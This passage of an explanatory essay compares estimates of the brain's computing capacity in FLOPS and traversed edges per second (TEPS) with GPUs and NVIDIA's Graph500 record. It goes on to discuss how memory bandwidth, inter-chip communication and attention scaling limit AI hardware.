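The ratio of FLOPS to TEPS also varies between machines. Carlsmith puts Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17 FLOPS, or roughly 2,000 FLOPS per TEPS based on its latest Graph500 score. The GPUs in NVIDIA's record run have about 20,000 FLOPS per TEPS if their 16-bit arithmetic is counted. At that ratio, the same TEPS range for the brain would correspond to between 3.6 × 10^17 and 1.3 × 10^19 FLOPS, about 40 times the estimate Carlsmith reports.

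He anticipated this problem, noting that the ratio changes over time. He also warned that the best balance between communication and computation may vary between tasks, and that evolution and engineers work under different constraints. Because he had not investigated the communication estimates in detail, he did not "put much weight on them", though he thought similar approaches could be useful.

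Overall, he judged that 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He relied mainly on estimates of what the brain's mechanisms do. The lowest of these allows about one floating-point operation for each spike through a synapse, so it can't independently confirm the TEPS range.

### One GPU or eight thousand

Modern AI offers a direct test of whether a capable machine must run into the limit that TEPS measures. An artificial neural network sends a signal through a connection by multiplying it by a weight and adding the result to the receiving unit's total. An H100 can do about 5 × 10^14 of these multiply-adds per second at its 16-bit peak. If each counts as a traversed edge, one GPU is near the top of the brain's range. Yet in NVIDIA's record run, 8,192 H100s together scored only 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, which is about one ten-thousandth of the peak multiply-add rate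 per chip.

The difference comes from how the edges are arranged. Suppose a layer of a neural network connects 10,000 units to 10,000 others. Its 100 million weights fill a square table. Each weight's position shows which two units it joins, so the GPU can read the table in order without looking up where each edge leads. It also has only 10,000 results to pass on, one for every 10,000 edges. In a shuffled graph, each edge may lead to a different part of the machine and need its own message.

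The GPU's peak speed also depends on using each weight many times. An H100's memory supplies about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, enough for 1.7 × 10^12 two-byte weights. To reach 5 × 10^14 multiply-adds per second, the GPU must use each weight about 300 times per read, so programs process many words or many users' requests together. A brain has no such batch. When the GPU generates an answer for a single user one word at a time, it traverses at most about 1.7 × 10^12 edges per second, a tenth of the low end of the brain's range. This is still more than 30 times the GPU's share of the graph record.

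*Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relies on the same kind of sharing. Its author argues in a comment that about 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 instances of a single brain-sized network, using perhaps a megawatt in all. On this view, researchers do not yet know the right algorithms, so hardware parity alone would have little predictive value, whichever unit was used to measure it.

Dense networks can also have a different bottleneck, as AI Impacts allowed. An artificial network with one weight for each of the brain's 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, at one byte per weight, would fill the memory of 2,250 to 4,000 H100s. Those GPUs could read every weight about 40 times per second, while the average synapse in a brain receives a spike every few seconds. The network would therefore need far more GPUs to store its weights than to match the brain's average rate of traversal. However, reading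 all the weights would take about 24 milliseconds, so the machine could not reproduce the millisecond timing of spikes by reading every weight at each step.

### Where communication still limits AI

AI Impacts predicted in 2015 that communication would become a very large bottleneck as neural networks grew, and in terms of energy it was right. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. Even if the fetched numbers were used 300 times, the fetch would still take about 200 times as much energy per use as the addition.

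A neural network too large for one GPU also needs fast links between chips. If several GPUs share a layer, they have to combine their results before the next layer can start. In training, groups of GPUs often work on different examples and must then combine their results into one update to the weights. Slow links leave processors idle, just as they do in a graph search. But the messages are large and follow a schedule known in advance, so the links can carry them much more efficiently than the small, scattered messages of Graph500.

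Some communication within a network grows faster than the network's input. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a step called attention compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other, so ten times as many tokens means a hundred times as many comparisons. *Beyond scaling* likens this to the way long-distance wiring takes up a growing share of a larger brain, and argues that communication eventually becomes the limiting factor in both.

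Engineers have responded by changing the networks. Sparse attention compares only some pairs of tokens, and a mixture of experts sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. *Beyond scaling* compares both to primate brains, which keep only a limited share of long-range connections. These designs need less computation, but they also make data traffic less regular, because the subnetwork a token needs may be on any of several GPUs. If AI moves further in this direction, a graph benchmark will become a better guide to its hardware needs.

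### "How fast a system can 'think'"

NVIDIA says in its account of the record run that the benchmark effectively measures how fast a system can "think" and connect separate pieces of information. The part about connections is reasonable, because a fast search finds which people, accounts or documents are linked and by how many steps. A person trying to remember how two acquaintances know each other does something similar.

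The Graph500 search doesn't judge whether a link matters, draw a conclusion from it or decide what to do next. It follows links in an order fixed by the algorithm until it has reached the whole network. NVIDIA contrasts irregular graphs with language models, which it calls structured and dense. Language models, the programs on its chips that come closest to thinking, therefore mostly do the kind of work that Graph500 was designed not to measure.
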